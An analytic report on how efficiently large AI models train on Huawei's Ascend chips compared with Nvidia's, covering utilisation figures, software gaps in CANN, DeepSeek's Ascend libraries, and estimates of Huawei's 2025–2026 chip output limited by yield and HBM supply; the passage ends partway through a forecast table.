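Several Chinese developers say they have trained models with more than a trillion parameters on Chinese chips. Published utilisation figures for large runs on Huawei's Ascend chips range from 30% to just over 50%, which looks as good as on Nvidia's. But nearly all of these figures come from organisations that ran the training or sold the chips, and developers count utilisation in different ways. Measured the same way, utilisation on Ascend is probably somewhat lower than on Nvidia's chips. All the figures are for the 910 series, and there seem to be none yet for training on the Ascend 950.

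### How developers count utilisation

Engineers usually call this measure "model FLOPs utilisation", or MFU. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula:

utilisation = tokens processed per second × operations per token ÷ peak operations per second

A token is a word or a piece of one. In training, each parameter that a token uses requires about six operations, two on the way forward through the model (a multiplication and an addition) and roughly four on the way back. "Attention", the part of each layer that draws on earlier tokens, adds more operations, and their number grows with the length of the text. The count includes only operations that the model needs, so it leaves out calculations that a chip repeats to save memory.

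Two developers could report quite different efficiency figures for the same run. Some leave attention out of the operation count. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a study of training software for Ascend, includes it but counts each pair of tokens only once, because tokens don't attend to later ones. The choice of peak matters more. An FP8 run looks about twice as efficient if the developer divides by the chip's BF16 peak instead of its FP8 peak. The figures in this section are relative to 16-bit peaks unless stated otherwise.

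Chip counts can also mislead, because software often treats each of the 910C's two processor dies as a separate NPU (neural processing unit, Huawei's name for an accelerator). *HyperParallel-FSDP* uses a peak of about 0.35 PFLOPS per chip, a little under half a whole 910C's peak, so a run on "8,192 910Cs" may have used only 4,096 whole chips. This doesn't change the utilisation, but some of the runs below could be half their reported size.

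### Huawei's Pangu models

*Pangu Ultra* (2025), a paper by Huawei's own model team, describes pre-training a 135-billion-parameter model on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend NPUs. It reports utilisation of over 50%. At six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly a tenth of a 10^26 run. If the chips were 910Bs, the run lasted about 80 days.

Pangu Ultra is a dense model, so every token uses every parameter. Dense models are the easy case because most of the work is large, regular matrix multiplication and there is no traffic between experts. Even so, splitting the model by layer initially left the chips idle for about 30% of the time. The team cut that to 6.8% by giving each group of chips several short stretches of layers instead of one long one.

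The following month, the same team's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reported on a mixture of experts with 718 billion parameters. Utilisation was 30.0% on about 6,000 NPUs, up from 18.9% in an earlier setup with about 4,000. Speed rose from 0.61 million tokens a second to 1.46 million, which is consistent with these figures, since 1.5 times as many chips at 1.6 times the utilisation should process 2.4 times as many tokens.

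Huawei's 30% utilisation figure is harder to reproduce. From the published dimensions (61 layers, each using eight of 256 experts plus a shared one), the model should use roughly 40 billion parameters per token. At six operations per parameter per token and 1.46 million tokens a second, that is 3.5 × 10^17 operations a second. Six thousand 910Bs peak at about 2.3 × 10^18, so utilisation is 15%, half the published figure. The same calculation for the earlier setup also gives half the published figure, so the team is probably counting something that the six-operations rule leaves out, such as attention over long texts. Utilisation improved on either count, but comparing Huawei's 30% with an Nvidia figure that uses the rule could overstate Ascend's relative utilisation by a factor of two.

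Huawei also fitted the model to the chip before training, by running about 10,000 candidate designs through a simulator and picking the fastest. A developer who brought an existing design to Ascend would probably get lower performance at first.

### DeepSeek's R2

The best-known failure is DeepSeek's. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing anonymous sources, that the company had tried to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 reasoning model, on Ascend chips after Chinese officials encouraged it to. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices, but they could not complete a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference (running finished models). People in the industry blamed unstable chips, slow links between chips and weak software.

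The report is second-hand and gives no chip count or utilisation. It still matters for interpreting the other figures. Companies rarely publish papers about runs they abandoned, so the published utilisation figures come from runs that worked.

### Runs since then

DeepSeek's next model, V4, came out in preview in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* reports that Huawei said its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, the lighter version. "Part" could mean anything from a few days of fine-tuning to a large share of pre-training. Until one of the companies discloses the training stage and the number of chips, the statement is weak evidence of how well Ascend handles training.

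In June, a group of Shenzhen institutions and Huawei said they had post-trained V4-Pro, the larger version with 1.6 trillion parameters, on 910Cs. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) traced the claim to a social media post by the Shenzhen government, according to which the cluster had at least 1,000 Huawei chips. One of the partners, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, then published the engineering work in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026). Utilisation was 34.22%, compared with 11.67% for the open-source recipe the team started from.

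The post-training here consisted of further pre-training on specialised text, then fine-tuning on worked examples from operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and allocation. Both stages use the same forward and backward passes as ordinary pre-training, so the utilisation figure is fairly relevant to it. However, the scale isn't representative of pre-training, because the fine-tuning set had only about 10,000 examples and DeepSeek had already done the expensive part of the training. Keeping 1,000 chips busy is also easier than keeping 50,000 busy for months.

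The best-documented pre-training run of 2026 is China Telecom's. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), by the company's AI laboratory, describes pre-training a 285-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses 17 billion parameters per token, on 8,192 910C cards with Huawei's MindSpore framework. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Китай обучил ИИ-модель на 285 млрд параметров* that China Telecom has released the weights as Xing4.1-Preview. Outsiders can therefore test the model, but they can't confirm from the weights which chips trained it.

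China Telecom's engineers mostly measured the time per training cycle. On a test cluster of 1,024 NPUs, with 16 texts of 262,144 tokens per cycle, their first layout took 36.4 seconds. No longer splitting the model by layer cut this to 31.8 seconds, and updating the parameters more efficiently cut it to 28.9. At that speed, utilisation is only about 4% by the six-operations rule, assuming that an NPU is one die. This surely underestimates utilisation in the production run, because much of the arithmetic on such long texts goes into attention, which the rule ignores. The result does suggest that long texts are expensive to train on with these chips.

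The engineers reserved particular processor cores on each server for training, which sped it up by 1 to 2% on 512 accelerators and by 5 to 10% on 8,192. The bigger cluster gained more because it is more likely to contain a delayed processor that holds up the other chips. They also changed the model from 60 layers to 45 wider ones, because the 910C is strong at matrix multiplication and weaker at other operations. This made training about 10% faster.

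China Telecom, which had already claimed trillion-parameter scale once, is now training models of that size in the same series. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), by researchers at China Telecom and Huawei, describes a family of models with 105 billion to over a trillion parameters, all trained from start to finish on Ascend.

The largest claim comes from Meituan, a food delivery company with its own AI laboratory, which says it trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat-2.0 on over 35 trillion tokens using more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* noted that the model was hard to check independently because it was not yet available for download. Meituan did not name the chipmaker, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*, so it is unclear whether the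 run used Ascend chips.

Recent Chinese mixture-of-experts models use about 2 to 6% of their parameters for each token. If LongCat-2.0 does too, its pre-training took roughly 0.7 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 operations, which is similar to Pangu Ultra and at most a fifth of a 10^26 run. No run that developers have described on Chinese chips seems close in size to the largest American runs.

There is little evidence for other Chinese chips. *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports Moore Threads' claim that customers have trained foundation models on its clusters, which range from thousands to tens of thousands of GPUs. It also reports that Moore Threads plans a 100,000-GPU cluster with the cloud company JD Cloud. The article gives no model name, chip count or utilisation for any training run. Zhang (2026), in *China launches domestically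 developed 100,000-card AI computing cluster*, reported in July that the supercomputer maker Sugon had switched on a 100,000-card cluster with every key part made in China. Sugon designed it for both training and inference, but has not said who is training what on it.

The most important test may come in 2027. DeepSeek plans to train V5, its next main model, on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), which relays a Chinese newspaper's unnamed industry sources. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) adds that the Ascend 950 would be the core training hardware. DeepSeek has made no public commitment, and a plan from a company that reportedly gave up on Ascend in 2025 is weak evidence that the chips will work. If DeepSeek publishes utilisation figures for a completed run, they would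 probably be the best evidence available on Ascend, because DeepSeek doesn't sell the chips.

| Model | Chips | Stage | Utilisation | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra, 135 billion parameters (2025) | 8,192 Ascend NPUs | Pre-training | over 50% | Huawei |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 718 billion (2025) | about 6,000 Ascend NPUs | Pre-training | 30.0% (15% by the short rule) | Huawei |
| DeepSeek R2 (2025) | Ascend, number unknown | Training, abandoned | – | Anonymous sources |
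| TeleChat3-MoE, 105 billion to over 1 trillion (2025) | Ascend | All stages | – | China Telecom and Huawei |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | Ascend, number unknown | "Part" of training | – | Huawei |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion (2026) | at least 1,000 910Cs | Post-training | 34.2% | Shenzhen institutions and Huawei |
| Xing4.1-Preview, 285 billion (2026) | 8,192 910Cs | Pre-training | – | China Telecom |
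| LongCat-2.0, 1.6 trillion (2026) | over 50,000, maker unnamed | All stages | – | Meituan |
| DeepSeek V5 (planned for 2027) | Ascend 950 | Pre-training | – | Anonymous sources |

### What CANN lacks beside CUDA

Developers usually write a model in a framework such as PyTorch, without thinking much about the chip. The framework calls kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two grids of numbers. Nvidia's CUDA platform provides kernels for its GPUs and tools to write new ones, and Huawei's CANN does the same for its Ascend chips.

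CANN has a counterpart for most parts of CUDA. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend, lists a runtime, a kernel library, a compiler and a library for communication between chips. Other software lets PyTorch run on top of them. CANN mainly lacks maturity. Nvidia's platform is nearly twenty years old, and most AI researchers learned to program on it, so someone has usually written and tuned the kernel that a new model needs. Ascend developers more often have to write it themselves. The study's example is vLLM, a popular program for running finished models. Ascend support comes from a separate project that rewrites large parts of vLLM and offers only some of its features, depending on the version.

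Writing a fast Ascend kernel is also hard. The chip has one kind of core for matrix multiplication and another for everything else, and the programmer controls much of the movement of data between them. According to *SLAI T-Rex*, each kernel has two parts, one that runs on the server's CPU and one that runs on the chip, and the programmer has to tune them together. People and AI coding tools also have far fewer public examples to learn from.

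The team found that communication between chips initially took 52% of the time the chips were busy training V4-Pro. Matrix multiplications took only a third of the remaining time. The slowest kernel calculated the backward pass of DeepSeek's attention method, during which the arithmetic circuits were mostly idle while the chip fetched and rearranged data. Each training cycle also launched about 206,000 kernels, 40,000 of which only converted numbers between formats.

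The team fixed much of this. It merged chains of small kernels into single ones and used an AI agent to rewrite others. One normalisation step became 11.9 times faster and the forward pass of another common function became 8.9 times faster, but the attention kernels improved by only 10 to 25%. Together with better scheduling, these changes nearly tripled utilisation on the same hardware. Nvidia users would not have had to do most of this work, because others have already done it on CUDA.

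Making up for the missing software is therefore mostly one-off work for engineers. A laboratory that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can afford a hundred engineers to tune it, but a small company may not. Some of the work must be repeated whenever a developer changes supplier or the model design, as happened when DeepSeek introduced new attention methods. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, said that Chinese chips' closed software makes it expensive to move models between them, according to Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*.

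### DeepSeek's Ascend libraries

On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released several programming tools for Ascend that it had developed with Huawei's help. Tom's Hardware describes three. DeepGEMM-Ascend does matrix multiplication in BF16, FP8 and FP4, and developers can call it the same way as the Nvidia version. DeepEP-Ascend sends tokens to the right experts in a mixture-of-experts model and collects their outputs, in both training and inference. TileLang is a language for writing kernels for Nvidia and Ascend chips, so developers no longer need to learn two systems to support both.

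These tools fill some of the gaps that the Shenzhen team had to fill by hand. Many Chinese models now resemble DeepSeek's, so their developers can reuse kernels that DeepSeek has already tuned. The release also gives the Ascend 950 a fast public library for FP8, the format most large developers would want to train in. The release helps owners of older chips less, because DeepSeek developed and tested the two libraries on the 950. The joint work on communication covered a system of 128 chips, which is large enough for running a model but not for a frontier pre-training run.

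Shan and Patel (2026) tested a 950PR for SemiAnalysis and, in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's software "already mature and well developed". They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027. Their view carries some weight because they ran their own tests, but they measured only a single chip's arithmetic and memory. The field study of vLLM, published three months earlier, was less favourable. Both may be right, since DeepSeek can write any software it finds missing, while ordinary users have to wait for someone else to write it.

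DeepGEMM-Ascend reached 99.8% of a 950DT chip's theoretical peak in BF16 matrix multiplication under certain conditions, according to the Japanese site Mynavi News. This is the speed of a single operation on a single chip, when the data is already in the right place. The kernel uses nearly all of the chip's peak speed in that case, but the result is very little evidence of how efficient a full training run would be.

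In the V4-Pro measurements, calculation took about half of the chips' time and matrix multiplication took a third of that, or roughly 16% of the total. The matrix circuits were already busy for 85 to 95% of the time in the main multiplication kernels, and raising that to 99.8% would have shortened a training cycle by perhaps 1 or 2%. Even an infinitely fast matrix kernel would have saved only about 16% of the time, while utilisation for the whole run was below 12%. The faster kernel will help a well-tuned run more than a new one, because developers will already have cut the other delays.

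### Why serving speeds don't carry over to training

DeepSeek's December comparison of the 950DT with Nvidia's Blackwell chips is the best evidence of how well Ascend can work in production, but it covers serving, meaning running a finished model for users. According to TecnoAndroid, each 950DT generated about 6,800 tokens a second, which is about 30% of Blackwell's speed and up from 2,469 before the latest improvements. It read prompts at 26,030 tokens a second, about a third of Blackwell's 77,740. It reached these speeds even though its peak FP8 speed is only 17% of Blackwell's. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had previously estimated that one Blackwell was equivalent to four Ascends.

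DeepSeek also compared revenue. At its off-peak prices, a 950DT generates 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour, according to Global Times. TecnoAndroid puts that at almost 40% of the revenue from a Blackwell-class chip. That percentage is higher than either speed ratio, so DeepSeek probably measured revenue and speed under different conditions.

MiniMax, another Chinese lab, found something similar with its 2.74-trillion-parameter M4 model. An Ascend 950DT generated 1,589 tokens a second while giving each user 100 a second, according to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips*. That matched the speed of smaller models on Nvidia's GB300, although the 950DT has half the GB300's memory bandwidth and 13% of its peak FP4 speed. This comparison is looser than DeepSeek's because the models differ.

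There are several reasons to doubt that an Ascend is worth a third of a Blackwell in training too, which would be much better than its peak speed suggests.

The 950DT comes closer to Blackwell in generating text than in pre-training, mainly because it has half of Blackwell's memory bandwidth but only about a sixth of its arithmetic speed. Memory bandwidth matters most in generating text and arithmetic speed matters most in pre-training, as Huawei's engineers also found in their simulations for *Pangu Ultra MoE*. An operator serving users also has to answer each one quickly, so it can't always give a strong chip enough work at once to keep it busy. Pre-training has no users waiting, so a Blackwell can run at a higher share of its peak speed.

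Reading prompts is closer to training because it needs a lot of arithmetic, and the 950DT's result there is harder to dismiss. It reached a third of Blackwell's speed with a sixth of its peak arithmetic speed, so DeepSeek used the Ascend about twice as efficiently. But reading a prompt needs only the forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, has to store or recalculate intermediate results between the two passes, and then updates every parameter. In the V4-Pro run, the slowest kernel was a backward attention kernel.

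Large training runs also use more cards than DeepSeek used to serve its V4.1-Flash model. DeepSeek spread the model's experts over 64 cards, and a broken card affects only the users on that group. In a large training run, one failure can stop the whole job. The Nvidia chips ran the same model, which DeepSeek designed partly around Huawei's hardware, so the comparison may favor Huawei.

DeepSeek's choice of chips is probably better evidence about training than its serving speeds. TecnoAndroid reports that the company still trains on Nvidia clusters and moves inference to Ascend. Huawei's chips are scarce, so DeepSeek may do this partly to use them where they work best.

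### A utilisation range for each side

Nvidia's chips also run well below their peak. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests aiming for more than 40% of peak in training. *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) reports 42.5% for a small dense model on 256 H100s. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports only 19 to 21% on H100s for Turkish legal models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, although small models often use large chips poorly.

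The most recent figure is for the B300. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that steady pre-training ran at 21% of the chip's peak speed, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. The peak used was 2.25 PFLOPS, for a lower-power version of the chip. Operations were counted with a simplified rule that leaves out attention, which would have added about 2% to the count.

DeepSeek's V3 is a useful comparison because it is a large mixture of experts, like most current frontier models. DeepSeek said in 2024 that pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 2.66 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so the short rule gives a utilisation of 35% against the chip's BF16 peak. But V3 did most of its multiplication in FP8, and its utilisation against the FP8 peak is 17%.

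The recount of Pangu Ultra MoE gave 15%. The Ascend 910 series has no FP8 circuits, so BF16 is the right peak for it. The two runs therefore achieved about the same share of their chips' peak speed in the format each mainly used. Most of Nvidia's advantage in this comparison came from the faster format, FP8. The FP8 peak speeds already include that advantage, so counting it again as better utilisation would overstate the gap.

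For a large mixture of experts, relative to the peak of the format in use, these ranges seem defensible:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Nvidia | 20% | 30% | 40% |

The low end of the Ascend range comes from the recount of Huawei's run, and the high end comes from the Shenzhen post-training result. The range excludes Pangu Ultra's 50% because that model is dense and few frontier models still are. Nvidia's range roughly matches what the H100 and B300 runs achieved, though V3 falls slightly below it. The low ends of both ranges apply to first attempts, very long texts and very large clusters, and the high ends apply to well-tuned runs on a few thousand chips.

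At the middle values, a developer on Ascend would need 1.2 times as many chip-hours as the peak speeds alone imply. If the Ascend run went badly and the Nvidia run went well, the factor would be 2.7, and in the opposite case it would be below 1. A factor between 1 and 2 is a reasonable guess for an experienced team. A team new to Ascend might start with much lower utilization, as the Shenzhen engineers did at 11.67%.

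The ranges for the newest chips are less certain. The 950DT has far more memory bandwidth for each operation than Nvidia's chips, which should raise its utilisation. But developers have had little time to tune software for it, and FP8 training on Ascend is new. Rubin has little memory bandwidth for its FP8 speed, so its FP8 utilisation may well be lower than the B300's.

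## How many of these chips can be made?

Huawei will probably make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Counted in H100-equivalents, its output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. The main limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), not processors, though poor yields make each processor expensive. Only about a fifth of the year's chips are 950DTs, the version Huawei designed for training, and the latest news from China's memory makers suggests even this estimate is too high.

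### Yield and die size

A chipmaker prints many identical dies on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across, and then cuts them apart. A speck of dust or a slightly misplaced pattern can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to catch such a defect than a small one. If defects fall at random, the share of dies with no defect is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the die's area in square centimetres, D is the average number of defects per square centimetre, and e is about 2.718. In practice defects tend to cluster, so large dies do somewhat better than the formula predicts.

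Epoch AI gives an example based on Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor, which measures 137 square millimetres. If 70% of these dies work, the defect density D is 0.26 per square centimetre. An 800-square-millimetre die made on the same line would have 2.1 defects on average, and 12% of dies that size would have none. Because the 70% is an assumption, the example shows how quickly yield falls with die size, not the actual yield at SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer.

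A larger die also takes up more of the wafer, so the number of working dies falls by more than the yield does. CSET, the Georgetown research group, calculated that 120 dies of 456 square millimetres fit on a wafer. The table uses a simpler estimate that is about 3% higher. Its last column assumes 0.14 defects per square centimetre, which would give the 910C's die a yield of 40%, the highest reported.

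| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield at D = 0.26 | Working dies at D = 0.26 | Working dies at D = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 459 | 70% | 321 | 380 |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 | 143 | 35% | 51 | 83 |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 | 32 |
| Near the largest printable | 800 | 65 | 12% | 8 | 22 |

Both Ascend chips use two dies. At the higher defect density, a wafer yields 25 pairs for the 950 but only 7 for the 910C. The 950 is slower in BF16, but a wafer of 950s provides about twice as much BF16 arithmetic as a wafer of 910Cs. In FP8, which the 910C lacks, the 950s provide nearly four times as much arithmetic as the 910Cs do in BF16. At the lower defect density, these advantages shrink to 1.5 times in BF16 and 2.7 times with FP8. Huawei accepted a weaker chip to get more computing out of each wafer, which mattered once SMIC had to make most of the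 dies.

The 950's two dies don't have to be adjacent on the wafer, so Huawei can test dies first and package only the good ones. The chip's yield is therefore not 35% of 35%. Packaging can still fail, which wastes both dies and the memory. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work.

### What SMIC's yields are reported to be

The most cited figures come from the Financial Times, which reported in February 2025 that Huawei had raised the yield of its latest AI chips to nearly 40%, from 20% a year earlier. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) repeated the report and added that Huawei was aiming for 60%. Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* identifies the chip as the 910C, made on SMIC's N+2 process, and gives 60% as the industry standard for similar chips. The improvement made the Ascend line profitable for the first time.

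Equipment problems probably explain some of the earlier losses. Tom's Hardware's 2024 article *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* blamed a lack of spare parts, too few maintenance engineers, and foreign suppliers' reluctance to service the machines for fear of US sanctions.

The 40% figure is hard to interpret, even if the anonymous sources were right, because it may count only flawless dies or also include dies that Huawei sells with faulty cores switched off. If it counts only flawless dies, it implies 0.14 defects per square centimetre. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, almost twice that density, 18% of 910C dies would have no defect and another 31% would have exactly one. Huawei could still reach a 40% yield at that density if it could sell most of the dies with one defect.

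Huawei sells imperfect dies. Shan and Patel found many versions of the 950 with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory, because only a fraction of the processors and HBM stacks meet the target specification. Huawei sorts both and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors, while Nvidia sorts only the processors. CSET noticed a possible sign of the same practice in the 910B, which has 20 to 25 active cores, compared with 30 to 32 in the original 910. Either SMIC's yields were too low to keep all the cores or Huawei shrank the die to save wafer space.

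SMIC's share of the dies is also unclear. TSMC illegally supplied about 2.9 million Ascend dies through a shell company, and McGuire suspects that TSMC made the vast majority, or even all, of the 910B and 910C dies. If so, the 40% figure would apply to at most a small part of Huawei's production.

No reliable public yield figure seems to exist for N+3, the process SMIC uses for the 950. TrendForce, citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, reported in 2025 that N+3's repeated exposures on older lithography machines probably lower yield, since each extra step can add defects. If N+3 produced no more defects than N+2, about 35 to 60% of 950 dies would be flawless. N+3 is newer and more complicated, so it probably produces more defects at first, and the true share may be lower.

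### Does SMIC have enough capacity?

Even with poor yields, the Ascend needs only a small part of SMIC's advanced production. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. Those chips would contain 2.14 million dies, but Huawei would need about 2.7 million because some are lost in packaging. At 51 working dies per wafer, SMIC would have to process about 53,000 wafers over the year, or 4,400 a month. That is 7% of its estimated capacity.

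Other estimates of capacity are lower. The Wall Street Journal put China's advanced output at about 30,000 wafers a month in 2025, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (May 2026) describes a plan to expand fivefold over two years to 100,000 a month, which implies a starting point of 20,000. Only part of this capacity can run N+3, and Huawei's phone processors also compete for it. At the yields above, a wafer produces 321 working phone chips but only 25 pairs of Ascend dies, so SMIC can earn more from phone chips unless Ascend prices are much higher.

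DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors this summer that a shortage of advanced manufacturing capacity would be the most prominent weakness of Chinese AI chips from 2026 to 2028 and would take about five years to ease substantially, 聯合新聞網 reported. His view deserves some weight because he buys these chips in large numbers. It also fits the 950PR, which probably uses no HBM and still sells out. Wafer supply from SMIC or packaging capacity may well limit production of that chip.

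Memory supply appears to limit production of chips that need HBM. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC's capacity would have allowed more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, but that Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000. In trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for access to TSMC or better lithography machines.

### The HBM stockpile

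An HBM stack usually contains 8 or 12 memory dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the world's HBM, and the US banned its export to China in December 2024.

Chinese buyers stockpiled memory before the ban. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 11.4 million stacks to China, 7 million of them in the month between when the controls were announced and when they took effect. Including stacks from other suppliers, China had about 13 million. A 910C uses eight of these 16 GB stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

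Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stacks, or about 166 million GB, went to Huawei. By the end of 2025, Huawei had used about 122 million GB, including memory lost in failed packages, to make roughly 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs. The remaining 45 million GB would make another 280,000 910Cs. HBM smuggled into China in 2025 would make about 150,000 more, for a total of 430,000 in 2026, which would use up the stockpile.

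The smuggling estimate is very rough. Epoch AI derived it from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of supplying restricted HBM to China. Patel and colleagues believed this route had closed by September 2025.

Huawei can't use the old HBM stockpile for the 950DT, which needs four stacks of a newer, faster type of HBM, each holding at least 24 GB. Supply of the chip depends on newly made Chinese HBM and newly smuggled foreign stacks.

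### Chinese HBM

CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory chips, is the country's main prospect for domestic HBM. Epoch AI uses an estimate that CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will reach 30,000 by the end of 2026. CXMT would reach the higher rate only at the end of the year, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished Ascend. Accounting for both cuts the 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Together with XMC, a much smaller producer, CXMT would supply enough HBM for about 240,000 950DTs with 96 GB each.

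That may be too optimistic. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT had sent samples of its newest type, HBM3E, to several chip designers, but only 20 to 30% of what it made worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. XMC had been building a small production line since early 2024, but no output had been confirmed.

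Stacking lowers yield because one bad layer or connection can spoil the whole stack. If all the losses came from stacking eight layers, a 25% yield would mean each layer succeeded 84% of the time, and SK Hynix's 70% yield would mean about 96%. A fairly modest improvement at each layer would therefore nearly triple CXMT's output of working stacks. This is a reason to expect fast progress once production begins, but not in time for 2026.

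The 240,000 950DTs would need almost a million working HBM stacks, before any packaging losses. If CXMT is still at the sample stage, Huawei must either have an unidentified supplier or be making far fewer 950DTs. Huawei says it designs its own HBM but has never said who makes it. In September it said that large-scale supply of the 950DT would begin around the end of the year, which fits lower production better than an unidentified supplier.

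Huawei got around part of the shortage by giving the 950PR slower memory. Epoch AI thinks this memory is closer to LPDDR than to HBM, and the quantities fit that view. At 112 GB each, 750,000 950PRs need 84 million GB, while Epoch AI's estimate for Chinese HBM in the 950DT comes to only 23 million GB. If the 950PR also used Chinese HBM, Chinese factories would have to be making several times as much of it as anyone has reported.

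### Output in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million. The table splits the 2026 figure by chip. The H100-equivalents are based on peak speeds, using FP8 for the 950 and BF16 for the 910C.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
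| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 |

Epoch AI puts Huawei's total output at 880,000 H100-equivalents. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output would be 3.8% of Nvidia's. The share rises to only 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

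The figure is lower for training in FP8. The H100 runs twice as fast in FP8 but the 910C runs no faster, so each 910C counts for half as many H100-equivalents. If the 950s also run at the speed of Huawei's 28-core grade instead of the roadmap speed, the year's output falls to about 600,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.6% of Nvidia's.

The 320,000 Ascend 950DTs equal about 160,000 H100-equivalents, which Nvidia makes in two and a half days. In peak FP8 speed, they equal 51,000 to 64,000 B300s. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 chips would take half of them. If the 256,000-card cluster that Huawei says it is deploying also uses 950DTs, it would take 80%, so 2026 production couldn't supply both.

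### Checking the estimates

The Wall Street Journal's sources also expect Huawei to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, according to 聯合新聞網. That matches Epoch AI's total, but the breakdowns may differ. The Journal's sources said Huawei planned to make about 750,000 Ascend 950s, apparently including both versions, while Epoch AI counts 750,000 950PRs plus 320,000 950DTs. If the Journal's figure is right and covers both versions, Huawei would need to make about 750,000 older chips to reach 1.5 million, or the total is too high. Epoch AI's memory estimate allows for only 430,000 older chips.

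Revenue is another check on these estimates. In May, Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, based on orders it had already received, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. At January prices, Epoch AI's 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs alone would bring in about $12.5 billion. This supports the estimates for those two chips, but Huawei's forecast is too low to also include 320,000 950DTs, which would add more than $7 billion even at early-summer prices. Some buyers may have ordered 950DTs after the forecast. Chips that Huawei puts in its own cloud would also add to production without adding sales revenue. However, if the $12 billion includes servers and networks, it covers fewer chips.

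The 2025 figure is more disputed. McGuire collected estimates of 200,000 from the US Commerce Department and 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans, and used 800,000 as a deliberately high estimate. Tsai and Li cite a Financial Times report that Huawei planned to make 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs. Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000 chips, including 653,000 910Cs, up from 507,000 chips in 2024, and argued that the Commerce Department's figure was far too low. Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 isn't an independent check, because its figure for the HBM stockpile matches that of Patel and colleagues and probably comes from them.

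At 90,000 yuan each, $7.5 billion would buy about 560,000 chips, which is between the two groups of estimates. Huawei had also installed more than 1,000 of its CloudMatrix 384 systems by September 2026, which would hold at least 384,000 910Cs. Total production up to then would have to be at least that high, so the lowest estimates are hard to believe unless Huawei made most of the chips in 2026. An estimate of 500,000 to 800,000 for 2025 seems reasonable.

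### Forecasts to 2028 and 2030

Nearly all the forecasts assume that memory will remain the limit. The table lists them with the assumption that matters most in each.

| Forecast | Year | Huawei's output | Compared with Nvidia | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 chips | – | No foreign HBM |
| McGuire, median | 2027 | 2 million chips | 1% | Steady growth from 400,000 in 2025 |
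| McGuire, high | 2027 | 4 million chips | 2% | Double the median throughout |
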